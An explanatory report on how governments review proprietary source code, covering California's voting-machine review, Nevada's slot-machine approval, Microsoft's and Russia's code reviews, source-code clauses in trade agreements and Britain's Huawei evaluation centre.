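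The review had two other gaps. Blaze and colleagues warned that their method was particularly unlikely to find a backdoor that a programmer had disguised. They also had full access to Sequoia's source code but never received everything they needed to build the software, so they could not check whether the code matched the binaries in the machines Californians voted on.

### What Bowen decided

Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use* reports that on 3 August 2007 Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems and reapproved them with conditions. Counties could use Diebold's and Sequoia's electronic voting machines only for early voting and, on election day, for voters with disabilities, with one machine per polling place. They also had to count every vote from those machines by hand. Hart's electronic machines and all three companies' paper-ballot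 scanners were exempt from these limits but needed tighter security and more auditing.

Bowen also withdrew approval from InkaVote Plus, a system that only Los Angeles County used, because ES&S had failed to provide its code, equipment and money on time. The state approved the system again, with conditions, in January 2008, after ES&S had submitted everything and reviewers had seen the code.

Under state law, a withdrawal could affect only elections at least six months away. The presidential primary was on 5 February 2008, so Bowen acted two days before the deadline. The deadline may explain the hurried schedule, which Bishop called the study's major problem. Bowen could also offer paper ballots as an alternative, since at least two-thirds of the state's voters had used them in the previous election. A government with no substitute for a product would find it harder to act on such findings.

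One of Bowen's conditions was that counties reinstall the software throughout the system. This removes anything added since delivery if the master copy is clean, but nobody had built that copy from the reviewed source code. A review also offers no protection if the supplier delivers a different version from the one approved. Later that month, Bowen alleged that ES&S had sold nearly 1,000 uncertified machines in California, in a statement that The Brad Blog reproduced.

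### How Nevada approves gambling machines

Slot machines present much the same problem, because players cannot see the program that decides whether they win, and a small change to it could be worth a great deal of money. Those responsible for unapproved machines can face disciplinary action under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Approval of gaming device or inter-casino linked system required*. The state's Gaming Control Board keeps a list of approved machines and can order a machine removed from a casino after suspending or revoking its approval.

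The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* defines a gambling machine's control program as the software that affects the result of a bet by determining win or loss. It includes the code that generates random numbers, the code that turns them into a result, and the functions that check the machine's own software.

A manufacturer applies for approval and pays for the inspection. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* typically treat a revision of approved software as a modification, so a company cannot send an update straight to the casino. A 2011 state law required the commission to register independent laboratories that could do some of the inspection and certification, according to the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Independent Laboratory Registration Procedures and Requirements* (2012). Under guidelines in force since July 2024, an evaluation may also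 include a physical inspection or a field trial (Lewis Roca, *Nevada Gaming Control Board Issues Gaming Technology Approval Guidelines*).

### Checking a machine with a hash

After approving a program, a regulator still has to check whether casino machines are running it. Gambling regulators commonly do this with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file by a standard method. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one.

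If the whole program were the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", SHA-256, a widely used method, would turn it into a string of 64 characters, called a hash, that begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence would produce a hash that begins ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to write a different program with the same SHA-256 hash as an approved one.

The laboratory would first review the source code, build the binary from it and calculate the binary's hash. The regulator would record this hash with the approval. Months later, an inspector would open a machine on the casino floor, copy the program from its memory and calculate the hash again. If the new hash begins with d7a8fbb3 and the other 56 characters also match the recorded hash, the machine contains the approved program, bit for bit. If it begins with ef537f25, the program differs from the one the regulator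 approved. The cause might be fraud, a damaged chip or an update that nobody submitted.

The inspector needs to calculate the hash on separate equipment, because a corrupt program on the machine could display the expected answer. The laboratory also has to build the binary itself or watch the company do it. If it takes the hash of a file that the company supplies, a match on the casino floor shows only that the machine contains the company's file, which may not correspond to the source code that the laboratory read. A hash also doesn't reveal faults in a program, because it changes only when the program does.

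### The inspector who cheated

These checks also depend on honest inspectors. Ron Harris was a technician at the Gaming Control Board when he rigged slot machines at casinos in northern Nevada, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Defendant in slot cheating ring gets probation*. Accomplices collected the winnings, including a $9,000 jackpot in Reno in September 1994. Harris pleaded guilty to four counts of cheating. The Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term* reports that he went to prison. He accused senior people at the board of misconduct, but the state attorney general's office found no evidence of it.

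He had also cheated in New Jersey. Police arrested him in Atlantic City in January 1995 after he and an accomplice used confidential source code to win $100,000 at keno, a game in which players bet on numbers drawn at random. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Former Control Board worker, ‘Fixer’ and a woman are in ‘Black Book’* recounts the case.

A hash check by an honest colleague could have exposed an altered slot machine. It would not have caught the keno fraud if, as the story is usually told, Harris used the code to predict the numbers, because the game would have been running its genuine program. Harris's case gives software companies reason to fear reviewers who exploit what they find, although he was stealing for himself and not spying for a state. Regulators can reduce the risk by limiting who reads the code and by sending a different person to inspect the machines.

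### Why a slot machine is easier to check than a voting system

An inspector can check that a large program matches the reviewed version almost as easily as a small one, because a computer can calculate the hash of a very large file. Size matters earlier, when someone has to read the code. Nevada's definition of a control program helps reviewers focus on the code that decides bets rather than, for example, the pictures on the screen.

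Gambling regulators have an easier task mainly because they control what happens after approval. The manufacturer chooses the hardware, and the program stays the same until the regulator approves a change. The machines are in licensed premises, where an inspector can open one on an ordinary working day. A casino or manufacturer that breaks the rules risks losing its right to do business, which is usually worth more than one rigged machine would earn.

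Voting officials have less control. Part of Sequoia's system ran on ordinary Windows computers in county offices, and reviewers in Berkeley could not know how each county had set them up. Officials could still record hashes of the approved programs, but they would first need a trustworthy build of the reviewed code, and California's reviewers did not have one. They would also need to check the machines close to each election. For software that changes every week, a regulator using Nevada's method would have to review the changes and record a new hash every week.

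## Source code shown to governments under company control, 2003 to 2026

Most large software companies will show source code to a government only in a room, or on a website, that the company controls. The company decides which code the visitors see, which tools they use and how long they stay. Microsoft has run such a programme since 2003, and Reuters reported in 2017 that several other companies had made similar arrangements for Russia. California's reviewers, by contrast, read Sequoia's code in a locked room of their own.

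### Microsoft's Government Security Program

On 14 January 2003 Microsoft announced that national governments could read the source code of Windows free of charge. It had already signed agreements with NATO and with Atlas, a Russian organisation acting for the state agency in charge of government communications. Microsoft (2003) said it was talking to more than 20 other countries, and it let each government decide whether to reveal that it had joined.

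Microsoft presented the programme as a response to governments' security needs, but it also had a commercial motive. *Microsoft Launches Government Security Program* (Galli, 2003) describes it as an attempt to stop foreign governments from moving to Linux, an operating system whose source code anyone can read. In June 2002 the German government had signed a contract with IBM for computers running Linux. Its interior minister, Otto Schily, said having an alternative to Windows gave Germany more independence as a customer. Microsoft's announcement supports Galli's account, because in it the head of Atlas said the lack of source code had made Russian authorities less willing to use Microsoft's products.

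Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* reports that the first terms let governments read three versions of Windows with a review tool but not alter, recompile or disclose the code. About 60 countries were eligible. Microsoft excluded countries under US trade embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea, and considered each country's record on intellectual property. Governments could not compile the code, so they had to trust Microsoft that it matched the Windows on their computers.

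Microsoft's current programme description, *Government Security Program*, says that over 40 countries and international organisations participate through more than 100 agencies. Microsoft's *Program Overview* adds that an agency must belong to a national government or a recognised international organisation and be able to protect confidential information. Participation is still free.

### What a visiting government can check

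Microsoft typically requires an agency to review source code online before visiting one of its transparency centres. Microsoft's *Online Access to Source Code* describes a portal where approved officials can browse and search the code of Windows, Office and other products but cannot change it.

Microsoft now has four centres. An older list included five, in the United States, Belgium, Singapore, Brazil and China. According to *Here's Where Microsoft Opened a Cybersecurity and 'Transparency' Outpost* (Vanian, 2016), the Singapore centre opened in October 2016, and Microsoft planned to open the Beijing centre that autumn.

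A visit lasts between a day and two weeks. Microsoft's *Transparency Centers* describes a private network with eight workstations, where visitors can search the code and use a disassembler, a tool that turns a binary back into instructions a specialist can read. They can bring other tools if Microsoft approves them. Suggested tasks include inspecting how Windows generates random numbers, which might interest a government worried about another Dual_EC_DRBG.

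Visitors can also compile components and compare the binaries with the ones Microsoft ships. This partly addresses whether the source code matches the shipped software, which the 2003 terms left open. But a match for one component is no evidence about the rest of Windows, or about the updates Microsoft releases every month. Visitors work on Microsoft's machines, so an agency worried about Thompson's attack would need Microsoft's permission to bring a second compiler for Wheeler's check.

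Visits are also too short for reviewers to read a large product in full. At the 100 lines an hour that Sequoia's reviewers estimated, eight people working eight-hour days for two weeks could read 64,000 of the tens of millions of lines in Windows. A visit is therefore better suited to a narrow question, such as whether the random number generator is sound, than to a judgement on the whole product. Reading the code online gives an agency more time but does not let it compile anything. Britain's centre for examining Huawei's equipment went further by employing reviewers all year round.

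Microsoft's descriptions of the programme include no findings from any review. This is only weak evidence that the reviewers found nothing, because a government that discovered an ordinary flaw would probably report it privately, and one that discovered a backdoor might keep it secret. The programme also doesn't require a government to reach a verdict, so outsiders can't tell whether reading the code has ever changed a decision to buy Windows.

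### Russia's reviews

Companies that wanted to sell certain security products in Russia needed approval from the FSB, the country's security service, or from FSTEC, a defence agency that counters cyber espionage. FSTEC often required companies to let a Russian contractor test their source code. If one refused, Russia could delay its approval indefinitely.

In FSTEC's records, Reuters' *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017) counted source code reviews for 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013, and 28 reviews in the three years before the report. The increase came after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and its relations with the United States collapsed.

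IBM, Cisco, SAP, McAfee and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed to reviews but kept the code on premises they controlled, which were in Germany for SAP and in the United States for McAfee. SAP did not even allow pencils in the room, according to Reuters' *Tech firms let Russia probe software widely used by US government* (2018). Cisco said it sometimes let regulators inspect small parts of its code, after checking them for vulnerabilities a reviewer could exploit. This precaution may well improve the product, but the regulator sees only a sample that the company has chosen and prepared.

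Echelon's 2016 review of HPE's ArcSight alarmed the US government more than any other review. ArcSight collects records of activity across a network and alerts analysts to suspicious patterns, such as a burst of failed logins. Its Russian customers included VTB Bank and the media group Rossiya Segodnya. According to Reuters' *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017), HPE said that the review had found no "backdoor vulnerabilities", but neither HPE nor Echelon would elaborate. Echelon, which had close ties to the Russian military, cited a non-disclosure agreement.

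Symantec let Russia review its anti-virus software in 2012 but stopped all government reviews in early 2016. It objected to laboratories that had ties to a foreign state or earned most of their money from tests that governments required. Echelon was an official laboratory of both FSTEC and the FSB, so the objection was fair, although Echelon called itself private and independent. Refusing also cost Symantec less than it would have cost some competitors. Clark, its chief executive, acknowledged in his interview with Interaksyon that the decision was easier because Symantec sold little in Russia.

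Other companies also ended or restricted reviews as publicity grew. McAfee ended its reviews in 2017, after separating from Intel. Micro Focus, the British company that had bought ArcSight, said it would restrict reviews by "high-risk" governments and require its chief executive to approve any it allowed, according to Reuters' *McAfee’s Latest Decision Could Change the Way Foreign Governments Conduct Cyber Warfare* (2017).

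### Whether a review helps an attacker

Echelon's president, Alexey Markov, told Reuters that he had to tell the Russian government about any vulnerabilities his team found. He said he did so only after alerting the developer and getting its permission, and FSTEC gave a similar account. Even if reviewers always follow this procedure, Russia learns of the flaw at about the same time as the company, and many customers take months to install a fix. A reviewer could also leave a flaw out of the report and tell an intelligence officer about it later.

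Reviewers do find flaws. Echelon's directors wrote in 2014 that the company had found vulnerabilities in half of the Russian and foreign software it reviewed. Steve Quane of Trend Micro, which refused a Russian review of its TippingPoint product, told Reuters that the best researchers could quickly spot exploitable flaws by reading source code. He had a commercial reason to advertise his company's caution, but his claim is consistent with the experience of California's reviewers, who found serious faults in three voting systems in six weeks.

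It is harder to say how much a skilled attacker gains from having the source code. Anyone with a copy of a product can analyse its binary with a disassembler, and researchers regularly find flaws in Windows that way. EFF, responding to the Reuters reports, argued that secrecy is poor protection and gives engineers a false sense of safety. After the SolarWinds attackers viewed some of its source code in 2020, Microsoft similarly said that it already assumed attackers knew the code when it planned its defences.

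Source code saves an attacker time, though EFF is right that a product should not depend on secrecy alone. It contains the programmers' comments and the names they gave to each part of the program, most of which disappear from the binary. The saving is probably small for Windows, which many outsiders have studied for decades, and larger for a specialised product like ArcSight. A flaw in ArcSight could also have been unusually useful. A former employee said an attacker might stop it from noticing an attack. But Alan Paller, founder of the SANS Institute, which trains security analysts, pointed out that an intruder would first have to get past firewalls and other defences.

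Reuters found no cyberattack in which a source code review played a part. This is weak evidence against the more alarming claims, because victims can rarely tell how an attacker learned of a flaw.

Jeanne Shaheen, a Democratic senator, wrote to the Pentagon that experts generally thought source code inspection unlikely to improve a country's security, because flaws are so hard to find (Shaheen, 2017). She also warned that Russia could exploit what it had seen in ArcSight. Both claims can be true, because a short, supervised visit is more useful to an attacker, who needs to find only one useful flaw, than to a government that wants assurance, which needs to know that no serious flaws remain.

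Early warnings about known flaws are probably riskier to share than source code, because the recipient doesn't have to find the flaws. Microsoft gives such warnings to security companies through a separate programme. In 2025 it restricted them for companies in countries that require firms to report vulnerabilities to the government, which would include China. It did so after investigating whether a leak had led to attacks on its SharePoint software, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025).

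### The American response

US officials had warned companies about the Russian reviews, but they told Reuters that they could stop one only if the product had restricted military uses or the arrangement violated sanctions. In December 2016, new sanctions made it a crime for American companies to do business with the FSB. Technology companies lobbied to soften the ban (Reuters, *Tech Giants Have Been Lobbying to Soften a Ban*, 2017), and in February 2017 the US Treasury let them resume the dealings needed for import approvals.

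Rob Joyce, the White House cyber security coordinator, called the reviews "problematic" in October 2017. He said he was more worried about competitors copying American products than about the security risk, according to Reuters' *White House Official Warns U.S. Tech Companies Against Doing This* (2017).

A Russian contractor had inspected the source code of ArcSight, which the Pentagon used to guard a network that carried classified information. The agency that ran the Pentagon's networks had not required a source code review before buying the product. Its contracts did not require suppliers to disclose foreign reviews, and HPE had not mentioned this one. Replacing ArcSight would have been difficult, because the Pentagon's logistics agency had written in April 2017 that it could not consider a competitor without overhauling its systems.

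In her letter, Shaheen asked whether the Pentagon required suppliers to disclose such reviews. The Pentagon replied in December that reviews by Russia and China might help those countries discover vulnerabilities, and that it was considering a disclosure requirement. The Washington Times (2018) reports that Shaheen, who had also led an effort to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's products from US government systems, then got a disclosure requirement into the annual defence bill. The requirement became section 1655 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019.

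Section 1655 prohibits the Defense Department from buying information technology, cybersecurity products, industrial control systems or weapon systems unless the supplier makes certain disclosures. The supplier must disclose whether it has let any foreign government review the code of a non-commercial product developed for the department, or is obliged to (Federal Register, 2024). For other products the department uses or intends to use, the supplier must disclose this only for governments on an official list of countries of concern. Both requirements cover the period since August 2013. The supplier must also disclose export licences it has held or sought for products containing code custom-developed for the department.

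The law doesn't forbid foreign reviews, but if the Secretary of Defense decides that one has created a risk to national security, he must take whatever measures he considers appropriate, which may include attaching conditions to the purchase. In ArcSight's case, the Pentagon would at least have been able to look for the same flaws as Echelon did.

Congress passed the law in August 2018, but the department did not propose the contract rule needed to implement it until November 2024. The proposal exempts open-source software, which anyone can already read. The department estimated that about 12,400 bidders a year would have to make disclosures. Asking thousands of companies about past reviews is a large effort, but it costs each company less than having its own source code reviewed.

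### China and India

In early 2015 new Chinese rules would have required companies that sold computer equipment to banks to hand over source code. China suspended the rules that April after foreign governments and business groups objected. In October IBM acknowledged that it let Chinese officials look at some of its source code in a controlled room, where they could not copy it. Apple's refusal to give China source code became public in April 2016, when the company's general counsel, Bruce Sewell, told Congress about it.

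The two companies may have responded differently because IBM sold systems to banks and large organisations, whose purchases the Chinese state could influence directly, while Apple mostly sold phones to consumers. Apple kept selling in China after it refused, so China's demand may have been less firm than Russia's.

Microsoft's experience in China suggests that giving a government access to source code, even for many years, can achieve little. A Chinese state evaluation centre has been able to read Windows source code since 2003. Around 2017 China introduced procurement guidelines for "safe and reliable" services. According to The Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China*, Microsoft says the Chinese government has not considered any foreign operating system to meet them. Officials may still use Windows, but they have to run more security checks and seek extra approval. Reuters examined six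 government guides to buying computer systems, published between December 2023 and May 2026, and five did not recommend Microsoft.

The explanation is probably that China wants to depend less on American companies, whatever their code contains. Its reviewers cannot learn from Windows source code whether the US government might one day order Microsoft to withhold updates or send a harmful one. The reviewers could also have found something in the code that they never made public, but this is less likely.

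India's draft smartphone rules would have extended such demands to a mass consumer market, but the IT ministry denied any such plan in 2026.

### Limits in trade agreements

Some governments have agreed not to make such demands. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade agreement among Pacific countries, took effect in December 2018. Article 14.17 forbids a member from requiring access to source code owned by a person or company of another member as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the CPTPP was the first completed agreement to include such a ban.

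The article has large exceptions. It covers only mass-market software, and not software for critical infrastructure. Companies may still agree in a commercial contract to provide their code, and governments may order changes to code to make it comply with the law. The agreement's chapter on electronic commerce also does not apply to government procurement. A member could therefore require the source code of the ministry's electronic lock as a condition of buying it, but could not ordinarily demand the code of every home router sold in its shops.

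The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since July 2020, has a broader ban. Article 19.16 isn't limited to mass-market software, and it also protects algorithms expressed in the source code. But it lets a regulator or court obtain the code and algorithms for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court proceeding, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. A regulator investigating a series of car crashes could use this exception to read the braking software. A rule that every foreign manufacturer must submit its code before selling a car would be much harder to justify.

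Both agreements also let members take measures they consider necessary to protect their essential security interests. A government that feared espionage could rely on this exception, although another member might suspect that government of protecting local companies.

EFF worries that such bans could obstruct legitimate checks on routers, internet-connected cameras and secure messaging apps. Its concern is well founded for the CPTPP, because these products are often mass-market. A government could still test them without their source code, but it would be more likely to miss a well-hidden backdoor. Neither agreement would have prevented the demands described above, because Russia, China and India are not parties to either.

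## The Huawei evaluation centre in the United Kingdom, from 2010

Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, agreed with the British government to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, because parts of the country's critical networks used its equipment. The centre's staff began examining Huawei's source code in November 2010. They were permanent, whereas government visitors to a Microsoft transparency centre have two weeks at most. A supervisory board published yearly reports on the centre until 2021, so outsiders know much more about its findings than about those of Microsoft's or Russia's reviews.

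### Who controlled the centre

Huawei owned and funded the centre, but GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, directed the work, later through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Permanent staff had to pass Developed Vetting, the clearance that Britain's intelligence services require of their own members. New recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months. In 2017 three recruits failed vetting after starting work and had to leave, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*.

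NCSC, the centre and the telephone companies that used Huawei's equipment decided together which products to examine each year, and an NCSC technical director approved the plan. NCSC wanted the centre to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. Huawei's headquarters was supposed to deliver source code within 30 days of a request and hardware within 12 weeks.

From 2012 the centre sent its findings to NCSC, the affected telephone companies and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details while the telephone companies protected their networks. It did this in 2019, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*. Huawei therefore accepted that a foreign intelligence agency would learn about flaws in its products, sometimes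 before Huawei knew the details. This was the risk that worried Western companies in Russia.

The oversight board began work in early 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from government departments, Huawei and telephone companies such as BT and Vodafone. They tried to reach decisions by consensus, but GCHQ made the final decision if they disagreed. The members agreed unanimously on each of the reports from 2018 to 2021. The criticism in those reports is more credible because Huawei's own executives accepted it.

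The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre every year, at the government's expense, to check that Huawei's headquarters could not interfere with it. The auditors looked at how the centre set its budget, hired staff, bought equipment, planned evaluations and reported results, and at whether headquarters supplied what the reviewers asked for. By agreement with the board, they did not judge whether the overall arrangement was suitable or whether the reviewers were competent and tested products well. They also did not examine who could get into the building or its computer systems.

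NCSC reviewed the staff's competence itself, and government security teams approved the building the centre moved into in 2018. But the yearly audit of the centre's independence, oddly, gave no assurance that Huawei could not read the reviewers' files.

The auditors found only minor problems in the areas they did examine. One awkward finding was that Huawei had received three reports in 2019 before NCSC and the telephone companies did. All three concerned low-impact issues, and the centre changed its system to prevent this from happening again. Huawei was also late with some deliveries year after year, though the board did not think this had harmed the centre's work.

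### What the reviewers found in 2018

By the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff. That year they completed 39 product evaluations, up from 27 in 2017, and three evaluations of larger systems built from several products. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), they reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the telephone companies. The total had risen, but the board thought it broadly in line with earlier years because the reviewers had examined more products.

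Many of the faults were basic. Some products came with default passwords or weak encryption, and others mishandled memory when they received messages from the public network. Some serious vulnerabilities that the centre had reported in earlier versions remained in newer ones.

The most detailed published study compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that exchanges radio signals with nearby phones. Huawei had intended the later version to include all its improvements, so the comparison was a reasonable test of whether the improvements worked.

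The reviewers looked at how the base station used OpenSSL, a free library of encryption code. Products often use it to process data from strangers on the network, so they need an up-to-date copy. The earlier version of the software contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, from four different releases, and 304 partial copies. The later version contained 6 complete copies and 17 partial ones. This was a large improvement, because an engineer fixing a flaw in OpenSSL has to find every copy. But the later version still contained fragments of ten releases, and it appeared to include code open to 10 publicly known vulnerabilities, which an attacker could have looked up. Some of these dated back to 2006.

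The reviewers also counted calls to unsafe functions. Suppose the ministry's lock sets aside memory for 12 digits, and its program copies the visitor's input there. An unsafe copying function does not check whether the input fits. If a visitor types 40 digits, the last 28 overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which might be the count of wrong attempts. A skilled attacker can sometimes use this mistake to take control of the whole device. A safe function takes the size of the space as an input and copies no more than fits.

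Huawei's own rules had required secure coding since 2013. The reviewers examined the binary for one of the base station's circuit boards, which handled communication with untrusted networks, and counted direct calls to both types of function:

| Task | Calls to safe functions | Calls to unsafe functions | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a block of memory | over 5,000 | over 600 | about 11% |
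| Copying text | over 1,400 | over 400 | about 22% |
| Writing formatted text | over 2,000 | almost 200 | about 9% |

An unsafe call is not always a vulnerability, because the programmer may have checked the size beforehand. But one exposed board had more than a thousand such calls, and the programmers are unlikely to have checked every time.

The source code also contained macros that made unsafe calls look safe. A macro is an instruction to replace one piece of text with another before the compiler translates the program. One of them had this form:

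`#define SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(dest, destMax, src, count) memcpy(dest, src, count)`

The name on the left looks like a safe copying function, which takes the destination, its size, the source of the data and the amount to copy. The text on the right is the ordinary unsafe function, `memcpy`, which receives everything except the size of the destination. A programmer could therefore use the safe name throughout the lock's code and supply the correct limit of 12, but the macro would discard that limit and the lock would still copy all 40 digits.

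A second type of macro did call a safe function, but gave it the amount of data as the size of the destination. If the data was 40 digits long, the function would check whether 40 digits fit in a space for 40, so the check would always succeed, whatever the destination's real size.

The board wrote that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". A more charitable explanation is that engineers used the macros to get old code past a new rule quickly and meant to repair it later. Either way, searching the source code for forbidden names would have misled a manager. The reviewers got more reliable figures by counting calls in the binary, where the compiler had already made the substitutions.

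NCSC also tested Huawei's management of its code directly. In June 2018 the board met at Huawei's offices in Shanghai, and officials stayed another day to discuss how Huawei tracked software from other suppliers. Huawei described its process and presented evidence that staff followed it. NCSC then picked OpenSSL as an example and had engineers search the live development database. The search showed that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including unsupported ones with known flaws. The test was quick, and it was persuasive because NCSC chose the example and Huawei had no time to tidy up the records.

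### Did the code match the equipment?

This work was of limited use if Huawei's equipment in Britain ran different code from the code reviewed in Banbury. The centre therefore tried to establish binary equivalence, which means that the binary in use matches one built from the reviewed source code, apart from differences engineers can explain.

The procedure is simple in principle. Huawei sends the centre a product's complete source code, along with the tools and settings used to build it. The centre builds the product and compares the resulting binary with the one Huawei's developers in China released to customers. If the two differ, engineers trace each difference to its cause. The centre can then check that the telephone companies are using that release.

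The centre first tried this in 2011 but could not get past the first step. A delivery team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the source code, chosen to cover the features that British companies had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to provide the full code and build environments, and it redelivered everything during 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, so the centre had been reviewing incomplete products for its first seven years or so.

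Huawei then worked with the centre on four pilot products: a 4G base station, the core of a 4G network, equipment for sending data over optical fibre, and the equipment at the telephone company's end of a broadband line. The work revealed a more basic problem. Huawei could not reliably reproduce its own builds.

The centre's engineers traced this to poor control of the build process. Huawei built its software on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that staff can create and delete as needed. These should have been clean at the start of each build, but many contained source code left over from earlier builds. Some build tools were long out of date, and some could produce different binaries from the same source code or changed their output depending on the machine's settings. Two components with the same version number could also contain significantly different code, and a newer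 version of a product sometimes contained an older version of a component.

If the lock company worked this way, one engineer might build the lock with the current keypad library while another accidentally used last year's. Both locks would have the same version number, but only one would include a recent security fix. The company would not know which locks were safe, so it could not tell the ministry. For the same reason, NCSC could not be confident that a flaw Huawei had fixed in one build was also fixed in another.

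British officials had first demanded that Huawei properly control its code and build tools in 2010. In 2016 a report by the centre described many of these problems, but Huawei rejected it. By early 2019 only the broadband product had a repeatable build, and no British company could install that version because it depended on other software versions that British networks did not use. NCSC and the centre concluded that Huawei should redesign its build process from scratch instead of continuing to work on getting one product at a time to pass the test.

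The results soon improved. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the centre had verified binary equivalence for eight product builds by the end of 2019. Its report for 2020 also gives a figure of eight but does not make clear whether these were the same builds. Huawei had simplified the build process for some products and promised binary equivalence for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020.

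Eight is few compared with the 42 product evaluations the centre completed in 2019. Matches still came from a special project for Britain, and NCSC doubted that Huawei would keep producing them. Huawei also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British companies, so the centre had to analyse each version. Huawei said they all belonged to one worldwide product line, but NCSC had seen no evidence of this, so it could not rely on reviews done in other countries.

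As the board pointed out, a match also does not show whether the code is well written or secure. It would not expose Thompson's compiler attack either, if the centre built the product with Huawei's own compiler.

### The board's verdicts and Huawei's repairs

In 2018 the board said for the first time that it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently dealt with the risks from Huawei's equipment, and it said so again in 2019 and 2020. The phrase describes confidence in managing the equipment over the long term, and the board stressed that it did not mean British networks had become more vulnerable. The board could give even limited assurance only because the centre's work had helped NCSC understand the faults in the equipment fairly well. The board expected new products to be harder to manage because nobody in Britain had that knowledge of them.

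NCSC believed that poor engineering, rather than Chinese state interference, had caused the defects, and the evidence fits this explanation well. A saboteur would have little reason to leave 70 copies of OpenSSL in a base station or make the company's own builds unrepeatable. But this finding covers only the defects the centre identified, and cannot rule out an undiscovered backdoor. Disorderly code makes a backdoor easier to hide, but also less necessary, because an attacker can use the ordinary vulnerabilities.

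Huawei accepted the criticism and in 2018 promised to spend $2 billion over five years on changing how it developed software. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this a "proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". Huawei had made similar commitments since 2012 without any noticeable improvement. In September 2018 the board had also asked for a plan to repair the 4G base station, a much smaller task. Most of the document Huawei produced described its existing processes and what they were meant to achieve. Huawei got another four weeks but made no substantial progress.

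A year later NCSC still had not seen a credible plan for the programme or a reasonable breakdown of the $2 billion. Huawei's 5G products were slightly better than its 4G ones, but NCSC saw no sign of a fundamental change.

An incident in 2019 supported this assessment. The centre found critical vulnerabilities in equipment for home and office broadband lines, in code that processed messages from users. Telephone companies had to take what the board called extraordinary action to protect their networks. Huawei fixed the vulnerabilities on time, but the fix added a command that switched off the product's other layers of protection. NCSC told Huawei to rewrite the code completely, and by the end of 2020 the company had fixed all the vulnerabilities and rewritten some of the code.

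Huawei did better at another large repair. Many of its circuit boards used an old operating system from another company, in which all programs shared the same memory, so a flaw in one program could expose the rest. That company was due to end normal support for the system in 2020. Huawei and the telephone companies had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the affected boards in Britain by the end of 2019, and they dealt with another 35 per cent in 2020. A further 23 per cent reached the end of their supported life, which left 25 per cent to repair. This was impressive progress during a pandemic because engineers often had to visit the equipment in person.

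The last published verdict was mixed. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) credits Huawei with effectively fixing every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, but the board also found "no overall improvement" that year towards the software quality NCSC expected. A company can promptly repair the faults that reviewers find while its programmers go on making similar ones. The comparison between years is less certain because pandemic restrictions on using the building cut the number of product evaluations to 24.

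Huawei responded to the 2020 report by asking for all suppliers to face an equally robust test, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. The request is fair, because the board's reports compare Huawei with good industry practice and contain no similar study of Nokia or Ericsson, its main competitors in Britain. They show that Huawei's software was poor, but not how much worse it was than the alternatives. The British government was by then preparing a law to raise security standards for all telephone network equipment.

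The centre's findings also did not oblige anyone to stop buying a product. The board had no power over purchases, and each telephone company decided for itself how to manage the risk. One company installed a system for handling text messages although the centre had raised problems with it. The company expected to move to a version that the centre would evaluate, but had not done so when the board reported in 2018.

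### Why Britain removed Huawei from its 5G networks

By January 2020 the HCSEC Oversight Board had published two reports giving only limited assurance, but the government still decided that telephone companies could keep using Huawei's equipment within limits. One condition was that NCSC must have a plan for managing the risks, and that plan included the centre's work. On 14 July 2020 the government announced that companies would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. The centre had not found a backdoor between the two decisions. The Board said it had no input into the 2020 decisions.

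In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. The effect on British networks was small at first, because the restrictions generally covered only products with more than 25 per cent American content. Huawei had also stockpiled parts and could replace many American components with its own designs.

On 15 May 2020 the United States issued rules that cut off much of Huawei's chip supply. A factory anywhere in the world now needed an American licence to supply Huawei with chips that Huawei had helped to design, if the factory used certain American technology to make them. Almost all advanced chip production relied on such technology. NCSC published an analysis explaining why the rules changed its advice.

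NCSC thought Huawei had two realistic ways to keep supplying new equipment. It could redesign its products around ordinary chips from other companies, which would be a major engineering task for some components. Or Huawei and its partners could develop chips without American tools, which would normally take decades. The centre would then have to examine unfamiliar tools as well as the products made with them, and NCSC doubted that it could recruit enough specialists. Even with enough staff, it might never gain confidence in the results.

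The rules also threatened the centre directly, because it was part of Huawei's British company, which was on the Entity List too. Huawei might not be allowed to send the centre the affected equipment, designs or binaries. A US government decision could therefore have stopped Britain's method of checking Huawei from working.

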